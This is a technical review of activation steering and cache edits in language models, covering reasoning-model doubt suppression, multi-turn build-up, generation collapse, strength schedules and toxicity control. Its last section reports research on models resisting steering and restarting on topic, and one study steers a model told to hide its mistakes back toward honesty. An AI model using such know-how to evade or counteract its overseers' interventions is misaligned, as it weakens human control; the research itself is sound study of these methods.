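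The two edited models scored 53% and 65% as high as they did when given the examples as text. In both models, the edit raised the score 43% as much as the text did. The underlying counts are small: over all 15 tasks, Qwen's scores amount to 9 patterns unedited, 29 with the edit and 55 with the text. Another test of defensive steering at the same strength gave a score of only 1.27.

Editing only the values may explain part of the gap. Pustovit calls this restriction the main difference from activation steering and leaves open whether it is fundamental or specific to rotary encoding. If the keys stay the same, the edit changes what later tokens get from the edited positions but does little to increase their attention to those positions. In Huang and Liu's number study, the keys carried a smaller but real part of the effect. Text also adds new tokens with their own keys, so the model can look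 up a particular example when it becomes relevant.

A stronger edit doesn't close the gap. Qwen did best at a strength of 2, and at 3 only 20% of its code was syntactically valid. Llama's code was still valid at 3, but its score fell at strengths above 1.5. Editing more layers doesn't help much either. In Qwen, editing the middle 12 of 36 layers scored as high as editing all of them, and editing the last third had almost no effect.

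Strong value edits also reduce factual accuracy. Pustovit stored relevant passages in Qwen's cache and added a vector to the values in the middle layers to make the writing more formal and detailed. Up to a strength of 0.7, the model still answered 72 to 73% of questions correctly and wrote slightly more formally. At a strength of 2, accuracy fell to 40.5%.

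## Editing a reasoning model at a paragraph break

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often interrupt it to check their work. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, a check typically opens a new paragraph with a word like "Wait" or "But". Vitenko uses a method called VERS (Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer) to edit the activation of the paragraph break just before the check, so that the model continues the solution instead. VERS does not edit the tokens between breaks, so one can measure how much the earlier edits influence them.

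Few of these checks help. Vitenko interrupted the model before and after 43,539 of them and made it give its current answer each time. Only 1.8% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Nearly all the others had no effect on whether the answer was right.

### One edit at one break

VERS builds its edits with a natural language autoencoder, the tool that turned "rabbit" into "mouse" in the carrot couplet. The last paragraph of the autoencoder's description predicts what the model will write next, and Vitenko replaced only that prediction. In the *continue edit*, the new prediction is an ordinary next step, and in the *doubt edit*, it is a sentence like "Wait, let me double-check that."

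The test used 200 correct solutions and two breaks in each, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a "Wait". Vitenko added the edit once, at a quarter of the length of the token's own activation, and let the model write 60 more tokens. The table gives the share of continuations in which the next paragraph had a doubt word in its first sentence:

| Position of the break | No edit | Random vector of equal length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
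|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Random vectors lowered the share by about two points at both kinds of break, so most of each large change came from the content of the edit. After the continue edit, the model still expressed doubt three times in four, because the odds of doubt started at about 28 to 1 and fell to about 3 to 1. Vitenko kept the edits weak because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

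These results don't depend on the cache, because the model predicts the first word of the next paragraph directly from the edited activation at the break. In unedited answers to another set of problems, 96% of doubt paragraphs opened with one of eight doubt words, so the test mostly measures a change to the next token.

The first token of a reasoning step can determine much of what follows. In two small reasoning models, *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) finds that steps opening with "Wait" turn into reflection more than 90% of the time. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that, on arithmetic problems, whole chains of thought ran longer when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when they began with "To" or "First", even when the experimenters forced each opening on the same questions.

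### One direction for every break

To steer whole answers, Vitenko averaged the continue edits from 35 breaks in a single solution into one direction, N, with length 1. At each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, the software adds it to the activation h at layer 20 of 28:

h → h + α‖h‖N

On the 1.7B model, α is usually 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation and four times as strong as in the single-edit test. The software edits every paragraph break without checking whether a doubt is coming.

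### What earlier edits do between the breaks

Vitenko's fixed-text re-run covered 1.93 million tokens from 789 answers to hard questions, which the model had written with an edit at every break. The edited run repeated those edits in their original places. For every token, Vitenko divided its probability in the edited run by its probability in the unedited run:

| Tokens | Ratio of probabilities |
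|---|---|
| Directly after an edited break (about 1%) | Median 793 |
| All others | Median 1.00; 99.1% between 0.8 and 1.2; 30 tokens above 10 |

A ratio of 793 is a shift of 6.7 nats in log-probability, and a ratio of 1.2 is a shift of 0.18. Answers contained about 24 edits on average. When the model reached a later token, all the earlier edits were in the cache, so the second row shows their combined influence, which was small almost everywhere.

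Vitenko pooled the other tokens regardless of their distance from an edit, so the re-run doesn't show how the effect decays with distance, but it does limit how far a strong effect can typically reach. There were about 19,000 edits, and about 17,000 of the other tokens had ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, which is less than one per edit. If each edit had strongly affected the next ten words, the count would have been about ten times as high.

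The measure is less sensitive to changes in the probability of words that the model did not write. Suppose a cached edit lowers the probability of "Wait" in the middle of a paragraph from 5% to 0.1% and raises the probability of the word in the text from 95% to 99.9%. The ratio is then 1.05, which counts as almost no change. This kind of suppression would be hard to see because the answers come from a steered model and contain few doubt words.

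The re-run also doesn't measure the edits' effect through the generated text, because even the run without edits receives all the words that the edits caused. A ratio near 1 at the fortieth paragraph means that the cached edits add little once those words are in place, but the edits may still have changed the course of the whole answer through the words themselves. In addition, 17,000 tokens amount to about 22 per answer, and in free generation a shift at any of them might produce a different word, which would then affect everything after it.

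### Why the steering still works at the fiftieth paragraph

If the edits fade this quickly through the cache, steering has to get its lasting effect from somewhere else. In an earlier test on 120 questions, mostly from GSM8K, Vitenko edited every break and counted doubt paragraphs by their position in the answer:

| Paragraph | No edits | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
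| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th–15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th–20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

An answer had about 36 edited paragraph breaks. Each new edit acts directly on the prediction of the next word, so unlike a cached edit, it doesn't compete for attention with a growing context. Its size also scales with the activation it changes. Nothing in this mechanism would make the fiftieth edit weaker than the first, and the fiftieth would work without the previous 49.

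The steered answers also showed no signs of accumulating damage. Repetition fell as they went on, and paragraphs stayed about the same length. But the last row includes only answers with more than 30 paragraphs, and steering makes answers shorter, so that row may describe an unusual group. The count also covers only English doubt words, so it would miss a check written in Chinese, and the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to competition problems. The evidence that steering removes nearly all doubt is therefore strongest for easy problems answered in English.

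### Whether spacing prevents a build-up

Steering at every token can make a model's output incoherent. Vitenko suggests that VERS avoids this because paragraph breaks make up only about 3 to 5% of the tokens. In the answers used for the re-run, the edits fell on only about 1% of tokens.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found independent support for this idea in *ReflCtrl*. They steered an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model toward or away from reflection, either at every token or only at the start of each reasoning step. Steering at every token markedly reduced accuracy on GSM8K at strengths below −0.2 or above +0.3. Steering only at step starts kept accuracy close to the unedited model's across the whole range they plotted. It was also more accurate than every-token steering when the two methods produced answers of the same length. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to attention,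 which passes each altered activation on to later tokens, so the distortion compounds.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, varied the share of edited tokens while keeping the vector and its strength fixed. They steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language as it answered ordinary requests, and measured the perplexity of the answers, which rises as text becomes less predictable and is a rough sign of lost fluency. One version picked tokens at random. Another used a controller that steered more often when the recent text had drifted from the target:

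| Tokens edited | Perplexity, random choice | Perplexity, controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 25.6 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 26.5 |
| All | 41.2 | 41.2 |

Fewer edits did less damage, but their placement also mattered. Editing 80% of tokens under the controller reduced fluency less than editing 50% at random. With roughly half the edits, the controller also achieved about 90% of the effect of every-token steering in making text express fear or sadness. VERS may therefore be stable partly because it edits at paragraph breaks, just before the model selects its next step, and not only because those breaks are far apart.

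Neither comparison isolates the effect of spacing, because wider spacing also means fewer edits. An experimenter could keep the number of edits constant by comparing 36 edits on consecutive tokens with 36 edits spread over the answer.

One of Vitenko's experiments shows that the effects of sparse edits can build up. Reversing the direction to promote doubt, with the same schedule and strength, raised the average number of doubt paragraphs per answer from 29 to 223. Answers became 230% longer, and 55% of them hit the token limit. The likely cause is feedback through the text. Each extra doubt adds a paragraph, and the break at the end of that paragraph gets another edit. Steering toward brevity has the opposite feedback, since fewer paragraphs mean fewer edits. Whether the effect grows therefore depends on what the edits make the model write, as well as on their size and frequency.

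### What happens at the breaks left alone

If the edits must be repeated to keep working, doubt should return wherever they stop. Vitenko tested this indirectly while trying to preserve the useful checks. A simple classifier used the activation at each break to predict whether a check that would fix an error was about to start. When it predicted one, the software skipped that break and the next three, leaving them unedited. For comparison, another version skipped random blocks of four breaks. Both versions skipped about 28% of the breaks.

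On 200 answers per condition to hard problems from the MATH benchmark, Vitenko counted the checks that either fixed an error or left a right answer unchanged:

| Breaks edited | Such checks per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 21.9 |
| All | 1.4 |
| All but random blocks | 3.2 |
| All but blocks chosen by the classifier | 8.1 |

If the model had expressed doubt at its usual rate at the breaks randomly left unedited, an answer of normal length would have had about seven such checks, or about five after allowing for answers being about 30% shorter. The actual figure was 3.2, so some of the effect seems to have outlasted the edits. The changes in the re-run were small, so the effect more likely persisted through the text than through the cache. A page of reasoning without a single "Wait" may make a later "Wait" less likely. Steered answers may also end sooner after reaching a result, which leaves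 less room for needless checks.

The classifier skipped just as many breaks, but it chose those where the model was likely to check its work. Doubt returned much more strongly there, even though edits from earlier breaks were still in the cache. An edit's lasting effect is enough to discourage a casual check, but not one the model is already likely to make.

### Changing the activation or banning the word

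Vitenko blocked the eight common doubt words as the first word of a paragraph, at the same breaks that VERS edits. This ban changes which word the model writes without editing its activations, so it can affect later text only through the words written. Its effect therefore gives a sense of how much a change in the text can do alone.

On 400 MATH problems, the ban removed 88.5% of doubt paragraphs and 24.8% of tokens, while VERS at full strength removed 89.9% and 32.2%. The ban achieved about three quarters of VERS's token saving without altering the cache directly. The rest of the saving may not come from the cache either, because the two methods replace "Wait" with different words. Under a ban, the next most likely word takes its place, and in one printed example the model kept checking, but in Chinese. An edit changes the probabilities of all the candidate words, including those that lead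 on to the next step.

### The price of repeating the edit

VERS shortens easy solutions at little cost and harms hard ones:

| Problems | Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, full test | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.8% | −0.82 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Competition problems | Qwen3-1.7B | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Competition problems | Qwen3-8B | 11.1% | −3.2 |
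| Competition problems | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| Competition problems | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22.5% | −5.6 |

Vitenko used a fitted linear map to translate the small model's direction for use in the larger models, and tuned the strength for each model. Greater size did not reliably remove the loss. On the hardest level of MATH-500, the 1.7B model lost 8.2 points. This may be because difficult problems need more of the checks that steering removes, though Vitenko's tests don't rule out other damage from the edits. On the competition problems, halving the strength still left a loss of 5.6 points.

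Using the classifier to steer selectively didn't solve the problem. It saved fewer tokens than random skipping (20.1% against 29.5%) and was no more accurate. It preserved twice as many useful checks, but also 2.6 times as many needless ones. A direction built only from needless checks didn't help either, because it was almost identical to one built from useful checks.

One practical advantage of renewed control is that it can begin late. In one test, the edits began only after the model, reasoning normally, had given the same answer at four breaks in a row. They cut the remaining reasoning from 2,388 tokens to 588, and accuracy changed by −0.3 points, with an uncertainty range of −3.2 to +2.7. Control can also stop without leaving much in the cache, which is useful as long as the words already written are acceptable.

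The drawback of VERS is that it requires access to the model's activations for the whole answer. If the edits stop halfway, only the text and a weak trace in the cache remain, and the model can resume checking at the next difficult step. A written instruction avoids this problem because the model can attend to it at every later token. On the full GSM8K test, asking the 1.7B model to "solve concisely" saved 34.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points, so VERS is hard to recommend for easy problems.

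Not every behaviour needs renewed edits. Zhu and Zhu steered the format of a final answer with an edit made before the solution began, whereas a reasoning model can express doubt at every paragraph break. Vitenko followed single edits for only 60 tokens and did not test whether one early edit could shorten a whole answer.

Training can also replace the repeated edits. Vitenko had Qwen3-8B solve about 6,300 training problems under steering, then trained the same model on the shortest correct solutions. On 1,000 new MATH problems, the trained model used 33.2% fewer tokens without edits, but scored 0.85 points lower. Training on the shortest solutions written without steering reduced token use by only 0.2%, so the shorter style came from the steered text. On harder problems, the model trained on steered solutions used 28.7% fewer tokens and scored 1.44 points lower.

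## Steering every token, and how stored edits build up in a conversation

Vitenko's edits at paragraph breaks leave little behind in the cache. Steering every token leaves no unedited tokens in between, so each new token attends to the altered entries of earlier tokens and also has the vector added to it directly. Late in a conversation, there are thousands of these earlier tokens. If their combined effect is large, a steering strength that suits the first reply may be too high for the twentieth.

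### A simple model of build-up

Eshraghi and colleagues use a short equation for this carry-over to show that their controller, which decides at each token whether to steer, settles down and doesn't oscillate. Without its terms for random noise and the model's resting level, it reads

xₜ₊₁ = φ·xₜ + g·mₜ

Here xₜ is how far token t has shifted toward the target behaviour, φ is the fraction of the shift that the next token inherits, and g is the shift that one edit adds. The switch mₜ is 1 if the software steers at that step and 0 if it doesn't. Eshraghi and colleagues treat the equation as a linear approximation. The table uses made-up values, φ = 0.9 and g = 1, so it is an illustration and not a measured law:

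| Step | Shift after one edit at step 1 | Shift with an edit at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 8.78 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 9.95 |

With φ = 0.9, the single edit is almost gone after 50 steps, while the renewed edit approaches g/(1 − φ), which is ten times the size of one edit. That limit would be twice the size of one edit with φ = 0.5 and 100 times with φ = 0.99. At φ = 1 the shift would grow forever, but Eshraghi and colleagues assume that φ is below 1. Spacing the edits out keeps the shift much smaller. If only every 25th token is edited, with φ = 0.9, the shift never exceeds 1.08 times the size of one edit.

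In this example, build-up is nearly complete after 50 tokens, well within the first reply, so it can't explain a decline over many turns. But attention lets a token read the whole stored conversation, not just the token before it. Suppose steering adds a shift of 1 to each reply, and each reply also picks up 80% of the average shift of all earlier replies. The shift is then 1.0 in the first reply, 1.8 in the second, 2.4 in the fifth, 2.8 in the tenth and 3.1 in the twentieth, approaching a limit of 5. If only the first reply were steered, the twentieth would still have a shift of 0.47. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a slow drift can arise over many turns even when each reply picks up only part of the average shift in earlier replies.

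### Steering over twenty turns

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts, such as islands or negative art criticism, in 30 conversations of 20 turns per method. They limited each reply to 300 tokens and kept the cache between turns. They chose each method's settings on the first reply and kept them for the rest.

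One of the methods was *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), the standard way to steer every token with a difference-of-means vector. Xenos and colleagues also tested their own method, CCS, which filters out the parts of such a vector that reflect incidental differences in topic or style. Another language model judged the replies. The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three:

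| Method | Replies with the concept | Fluent replies | Replies with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |
| Written instruction | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

Under CAA, the concept appeared as often at the end of the conversation as at the start, but by the end most replies had turned into repetition loops. The conversation's length alone can't explain the loops, because the unsteered model stayed fluent throughout. The concept's presence in the text can't explain them alone either, because the model given a written instruction also stayed fluent.

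Xenos and colleagues say that the other steering methods degrade "under persistent KV caching", but the multi-turn test never has the model reread the same conversation with a clean cache. The repeated text could also sustain the loops, as it may have done in the "Strategy:" loops under cache steering. Rebuilding the cache without steering at the tenth turn would separate the effect of the stored edits from that of the text. CAA was also close to its limit from the start, since a third of its early replies weren't fluent.

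Fluency depends heavily on the vector's direction. CAA and CCS use the same code to add their vectors, at strengths from the same range, yet CCS kept most of its replies fluent. Its fluency still fell by 15 points, and Xenos and colleagues suggest that conversations longer than 20 turns may need a strength that decreases over time.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found a milder decline in a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. A system prompt told the model to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive, and they steered it back toward honesty or compassion. An unsteered copy of the model played the user. They compared a fixed vector with two methods that first measure a token's position ρ along the steering direction v and edit it only if ρ is below a threshold m. One of these methods moves the token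 to a set target s:

h → h + (s − ρ)·v if ρ < m

The other reflects the token across the threshold, so the token moves in proportion to how far below the threshold it was.

All three methods restored honesty over five turns and compassion over ten. With the fixed vector, the model stayed coherent in the honesty conversations but became less coherent over the compassion ones. With the threshold methods, it stayed coherent in both. The model also reused the most sentences and phrases from earlier turns with the fixed vector, and the fewest with the reflecting method. Repetition rises in any long conversation, so Herbster and colleagues compared each method with unsteered runs.

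A threshold limits build-up because the shift inherited from earlier steered tokens counts toward it. If that shift is already large enough, the software adds nothing. Suppose the software in the first illustration above steers only when the shift is below 5. The shift then hovers around 5 instead of climbing to 10, and the software edits about every second token.

### When steering breaks the text

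Steering can also ruin a single reply. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for seven behaviours relevant to alignment. It distinguishes *repetition collapse*, in which the model gets stuck in a loop, from *truncation collapse*, in which the output is cut short. Collapse can start abruptly, and steering strength alone doesn't determine when. The risk is higher for some behaviours than others, and it can also differ between steering toward a behaviour and steering away from it.

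*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from four models and seven behaviours. Raj looked for the CAA settings that changed behaviour most while lowering capability by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The usable range depended on the model, the behaviour, the direction and the layer. Settings that passed the chosen benchmarks could still harm abilities those benchmarks didn't cover. Their effects also carried over unevenly to free-form text, so a developer can't assume that a strength tuned on short test questions is safe for long answers.

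*The Sharp Directions Are Against You (2026)* attributes most of the problems CAA causes during generation to a small part of the steering vector, along which the model's behaviour is especially sensitive. Removing that part barely changes the vector's direction and length in any single pass, but it produced better open-ended text than ordinary CAA in all 25 conditions tested. This is consistent with small disturbances adding up over many tokens, but doesn't prove it, since a sensitive direction could also do harm at a single step.

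The cache probably contributes little to some collapses. *Steering the Language Axis (2026)* steers small models from one language to another at every depth. In all 20 combinations of model and direction, sufficiently strong steering in the late layers made generation fail in some way. Repetition rose sharply, and in 19 of the 20 the model's predictions became concentrated on fewer tokens. Edits in late layers change few stored entries, so the likelier causes are the steering's direct effect on each new word and the repeated words already in the text. Checking only the output language would miss the failure, because a model can appear to have switched languages almost completely when its text has already begun to collapse.

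The number of edited tokens is a poor guide to the risk as well. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering (2026)* lists the maximum strengths used in its experiments:

| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| Every output token | 50 | 80 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Every prompt and output token | 3 | 3 |

These are the upper ends of the test ranges, not measured breaking points. Still, if damage added up over generated tokens, we would expect a much lower maximum for steering every output token than for steering one prompt token. Instead, the maximum drops sharply when the whole prompt is steered. One possible reason is that every entry in the context is then already altered when the model generates the first word of its answer, whereas steering only the output leaves the prompt's entries unaltered for later tokens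 to attend to.

### Reducing the strength as the text grows

If the generated text starts to sustain a behaviour, the software can steer less as the answer goes on. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) ran an early test of this on Mistral 7B in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They steered toward four languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style. One schedule steered only the first generation step, another kept the strength constant, and a third lowered it steadily to zero by the end.

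Steering only the first step did poorly except for safe and formal answers, which the model tends to give anyway. It almost never changed the language. In one example, the question was about two types of desert biomes and the target language was Italian. The edit produced a correct first word, "Due", Italian for "two". But "due" is also an English word, and the model continued in English: "Due to the arid climate, deserts are characterized by extreme temperature". The edit's trace in the cache was too weak to make the model continue in Italian.

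Constant steering controlled the output reliably but damaged fluency at high strengths. At four times the normal strength, the model wrote nonsense made up of Italian words. The declining schedule kept this control and damaged fluency less, though it was still too strong for some properties.

Scalena and colleagues therefore let the model's own predictions set the strength. At each step i, their method computes one set of next-token probabilities without steering, p, and another with strong steering, q. It then measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical, and uses that gap as the strength, up to a maximum of 2:

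αᵢ = min(KL(p‖q), 2)

The calculation includes only the most likely tokens. Setting the strength this way gave the best balance of control and fluency in most cases that combined a language with a second property. The strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens. For languages, it fell once the model had written a few complete words in the target language, and for unsafe answers, once the model had begun to comply. In the formula, p comes from the unsteered model given the text so far, so a small gap suggests that the text alone now leads the model to predictions similar to those steering would produce, without help from edited entries in the cache.

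Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used a fixed schedule with a much steeper decline. At generation step t, counted from zero, the strength is

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the steering strength is 400 at the first step, 119 at the second and 50 at the third, and falls below 1 by t = 13. The steering was meant to make Gemma 2 models reason step by step. At a constant strength of 600, the 2-billion-parameter model wrote only "Since Since Since", and at a constant 200 it kept some accuracy but did worse than with the decaying schedule. Slower declines, with k = 1 or 2, also gave lower accuracy than k = 3 or 4.

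Xie compared the decaying edit with a single word appended to the prompt. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.3% |
| One appended word ("Since" or "to") | 16.4% | 48.7% |
| Decaying steering | 16.8% | 49.1% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.2% | 69.6% |

The word alone matched the edit to within half a point, much as "To" accounted for most of a trained vector's effect in Sinii and colleagues' work. For this task, steering seems to be necessary only long enough to set the opening, and continuing it after that mostly adds risk.

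*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS, adjusts the strength by content instead of time. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained a small classifier at each layer to tell toxic sentences from neutral ones, using 32 examples of each. Its output h, between 0 and 1, decides how much of the steering a token receives:

new activation = (1 − h) × original + h × steered

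They compared methods at settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered MMLU scores by at most 3%. Within those limits, DSAS reduced the toxicity left by CAA in all three models tested:

| Toxicity of the output | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

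DSAS also limits its steering within a token. If steering in the lower layers has already moved an activation away from toxicity, the classifiers in higher layers assign a lower h, so less steering is added there. The same should apply to influence carried over from earlier tokens, but the tests measured toxicity, perplexity and MMLU scores, not whether edits build up over a long conversation.

### How long a behaviour needs steering

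These results suggest that direct steering has to last until the text itself makes the behaviour likely to continue. One word can be enough to start step-by-step reasoning, but establishing a language takes a few because the first may be ambiguous. This helps explain why Zhu and Zhu could get refusals by steering one token, while the same approach failed for Italian. In the collapse study, steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and preserved the intended effect, which suggests that much of the later steering was unnecessary for the behaviours tested.

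Toxicity is different because a polite opening doesn't rule out an insult three sentences later. A schedule that only counts tokens may stop steering too soon, so a method that checks each token, like DSAS, makes more sense. The same is true of honesty in Herbster and colleagues' conversations, where the instruction to deceive stays in the context and the model can follow it each time it answers a new question.

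It is less clear whether formatting needs constant steering, because Xie didn't try a decaying schedule on these tasks. With constant strength, 95.6% of answers were in lowercase, compared with none when the model had neither steering nor an instruction. Steering toward JSON, a structured data format, worked in 97.6% of cases. Every steered JSON answer began with "fastjson", but appending that word to the prompt worked less well than steering, so the vector did more than produce the opening word. The first dozen lowercase words may well be enough to keep the model writing in lowercase, and switching the vector off at that point would be an easy test.

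## When the model returns to the subject despite steering

In most of the experiments so far, the words an edit produced helped prolong its effect, but they can also counteract it. If steering pushes an answer off the subject, the context contains both the off-topic sentences and the user's question, and the model sometimes stops, writes something like "Wait, that's not right" and starts again.

### Restarts under steering

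McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied these restarts in Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took their steering directions from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features. They asked the models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered toward an unrelated feature, such as culinary terms.

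This steering acts at every generated token, so it is not a single-position edit, and it stays on when the model restarts.

McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the attempts and counted a new one only where the response openly started over. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8%. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in under 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering.

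In one example, the 70B model had to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained the calculation properly. The score rose from 0 to 75, though the second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, a rule from optics.

Directions taken from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of successful restarts (3.6% of 278 responses), so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Restarts were most common when the steering strength was slightly below the calibrated level, and stronger steering led to repetition instead. The count misses answers that drift back to the subject without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried to score those, but dropped the measure because it gave them much higher scores than a human did. The smaller models may therefore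 recover more often than these figures show.

### The steered text without the steering

A restart could be a response to the off-topic words or to the altered activations behind them. To tell which, McKenzie and colleagues cut off steered responses after 500 to 2,000 characters and had the unsteered model continue each one as if it were its own answer. This test corresponds to the condition in the four-way comparison of texts and caches that pairs text from the edited run with a clean cache. Zhu and Zhu's experiments with short edits have no such control.

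| Condition | Responses with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 characters of steered text | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout | 2–3% | about 50% |

The off-topic words are enough to cause a restart. Multiplying the two columns gives successful restarts in roughly 7 to 13% of unsteered continuations, compared with 1 to 1.5% under steering. Steering therefore produces text that prompts the model to correct itself, but while it stays on, it makes those corrections rarer and worse. A restart also doesn't prove that the model has detected the edit itself. Researchers test that more directly by asking models about their own state.

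The steered rate is lower here than the 7.4% in the main experiment because this test included only responses with long off-topic openings, which excluded those where the model restarted early. McKenzie and colleagues kept only overall figures for the steered runs, so the table can't show how the two conditions compare at each length.

The control, in which the unsteered model rereads the opening, also removes the direct push on new tokens and the steered cache entries at the same time. An experimenter could separate their effects by switching off the steering after the opening and keeping the original cache. That condition would be closest to a one-time edit, after which only the words and the stored entries remain. If the model then recovered as often as it does with a clean cache, the stored entries would be doing little to prevent a correction.

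### Staying on the subject after a restart

After a restart, the steering keeps pushing toward the unrelated topic, yet the answer often stays on the subject. The new on-topic words might be enough to keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 episodes from Llama-3.3-70B, using a simpler relevance score and keeping the steering on in all three conditions:

| Steered text | Mean score |
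|---|---|
| With no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| After the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The supplied opening was as long as the text that followed the model's own restart. It raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own restart raised it by about 46. Recent on-topic words therefore account for about half of the recovery.

The other half may still come from text. A phrase like "I made a mistake" marks the earlier topic as wrong, which a generic opening doesn't do. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest that restarting may activate other internal mechanisms, or that the model may use the steering itself as a clue to what it should suppress.

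Selection could also explain part of the gap. They count an episode only if the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the third row contains only texts that had already improved. The other two rows contain new continuations that were not filtered this way. A fairer comparison would generate several new steered continuations from the point just after each restart phrase and score them all.

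### Making restarts rarer or more common

To look for features involved in restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's answers paired with the right questions and with the wrong ones, which gave 26 features. Setting these to zero during steering lowered the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share with a successful restart from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity left successful restarts at 4.2%, so the reduction is specific to the chosen set. About three quarters of restarts still occurred with the 26 features zeroed.

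Eight of the 26 features were more active when the text was on topic, and zeroing only those eight also reduced restarts on 20 new questions, so the features do not simply detect off-topic text. The samples for those questions were small. Zeroing all 26 features lowered successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 responses to 9.

An instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect. When Llama-3.3-70B was told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose to 31.7% and successful restarts to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still improved the answer. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without raising their success rate. Both results fit the comparison with unsteered text, where corrections nearly always worked once the steering was off.

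### When a reasoning model corrects a wrong step

Off-topic text is easy to recognise, but an edit might instead cause a wrong number or a faulty inference. Several studies insert such an error directly into a model's written reasoning. Since they change only the words, they measure how the error affects later output through the text alone.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct solutions from nine reasoning models and interfered at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They added a faulty step or a false fact, for example, or replaced a step with unrelated text. Each model then continued its own solution eight times. In most cases, nearly all problems still came out right in at least five of the eight. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion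 parameters, recovered least often.

Models usually began to recover by expressing doubt. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped right after the change and returned to normal within about five sentences. A faulty step lengthened the reasoning by 9 to 32% in eight of the nine models, so an error can affect the later text even when the answer stays the same.

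Recovery depends mainly on which model continues the solution. When the 1.5B model continued a disturbed solution begun by QwQ-32B, it passed the five-in-eight test on 67% of problems, about the same as with its own solutions. When QwQ-32B continued one begun by the 1.5B model, it passed on 97%.

von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, which added no errors but removed most of its hesitation. Of the changes they tested, this one reduced accuracy most consistently. The reasoning models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. This supports the text-based explanation for Vitenko's finding that doubt stayed below its usual rate at paragraph breaks randomly left unedited. Reasoning that contains little doubt makes later doubt less likely, even with no edited entries in the cache.

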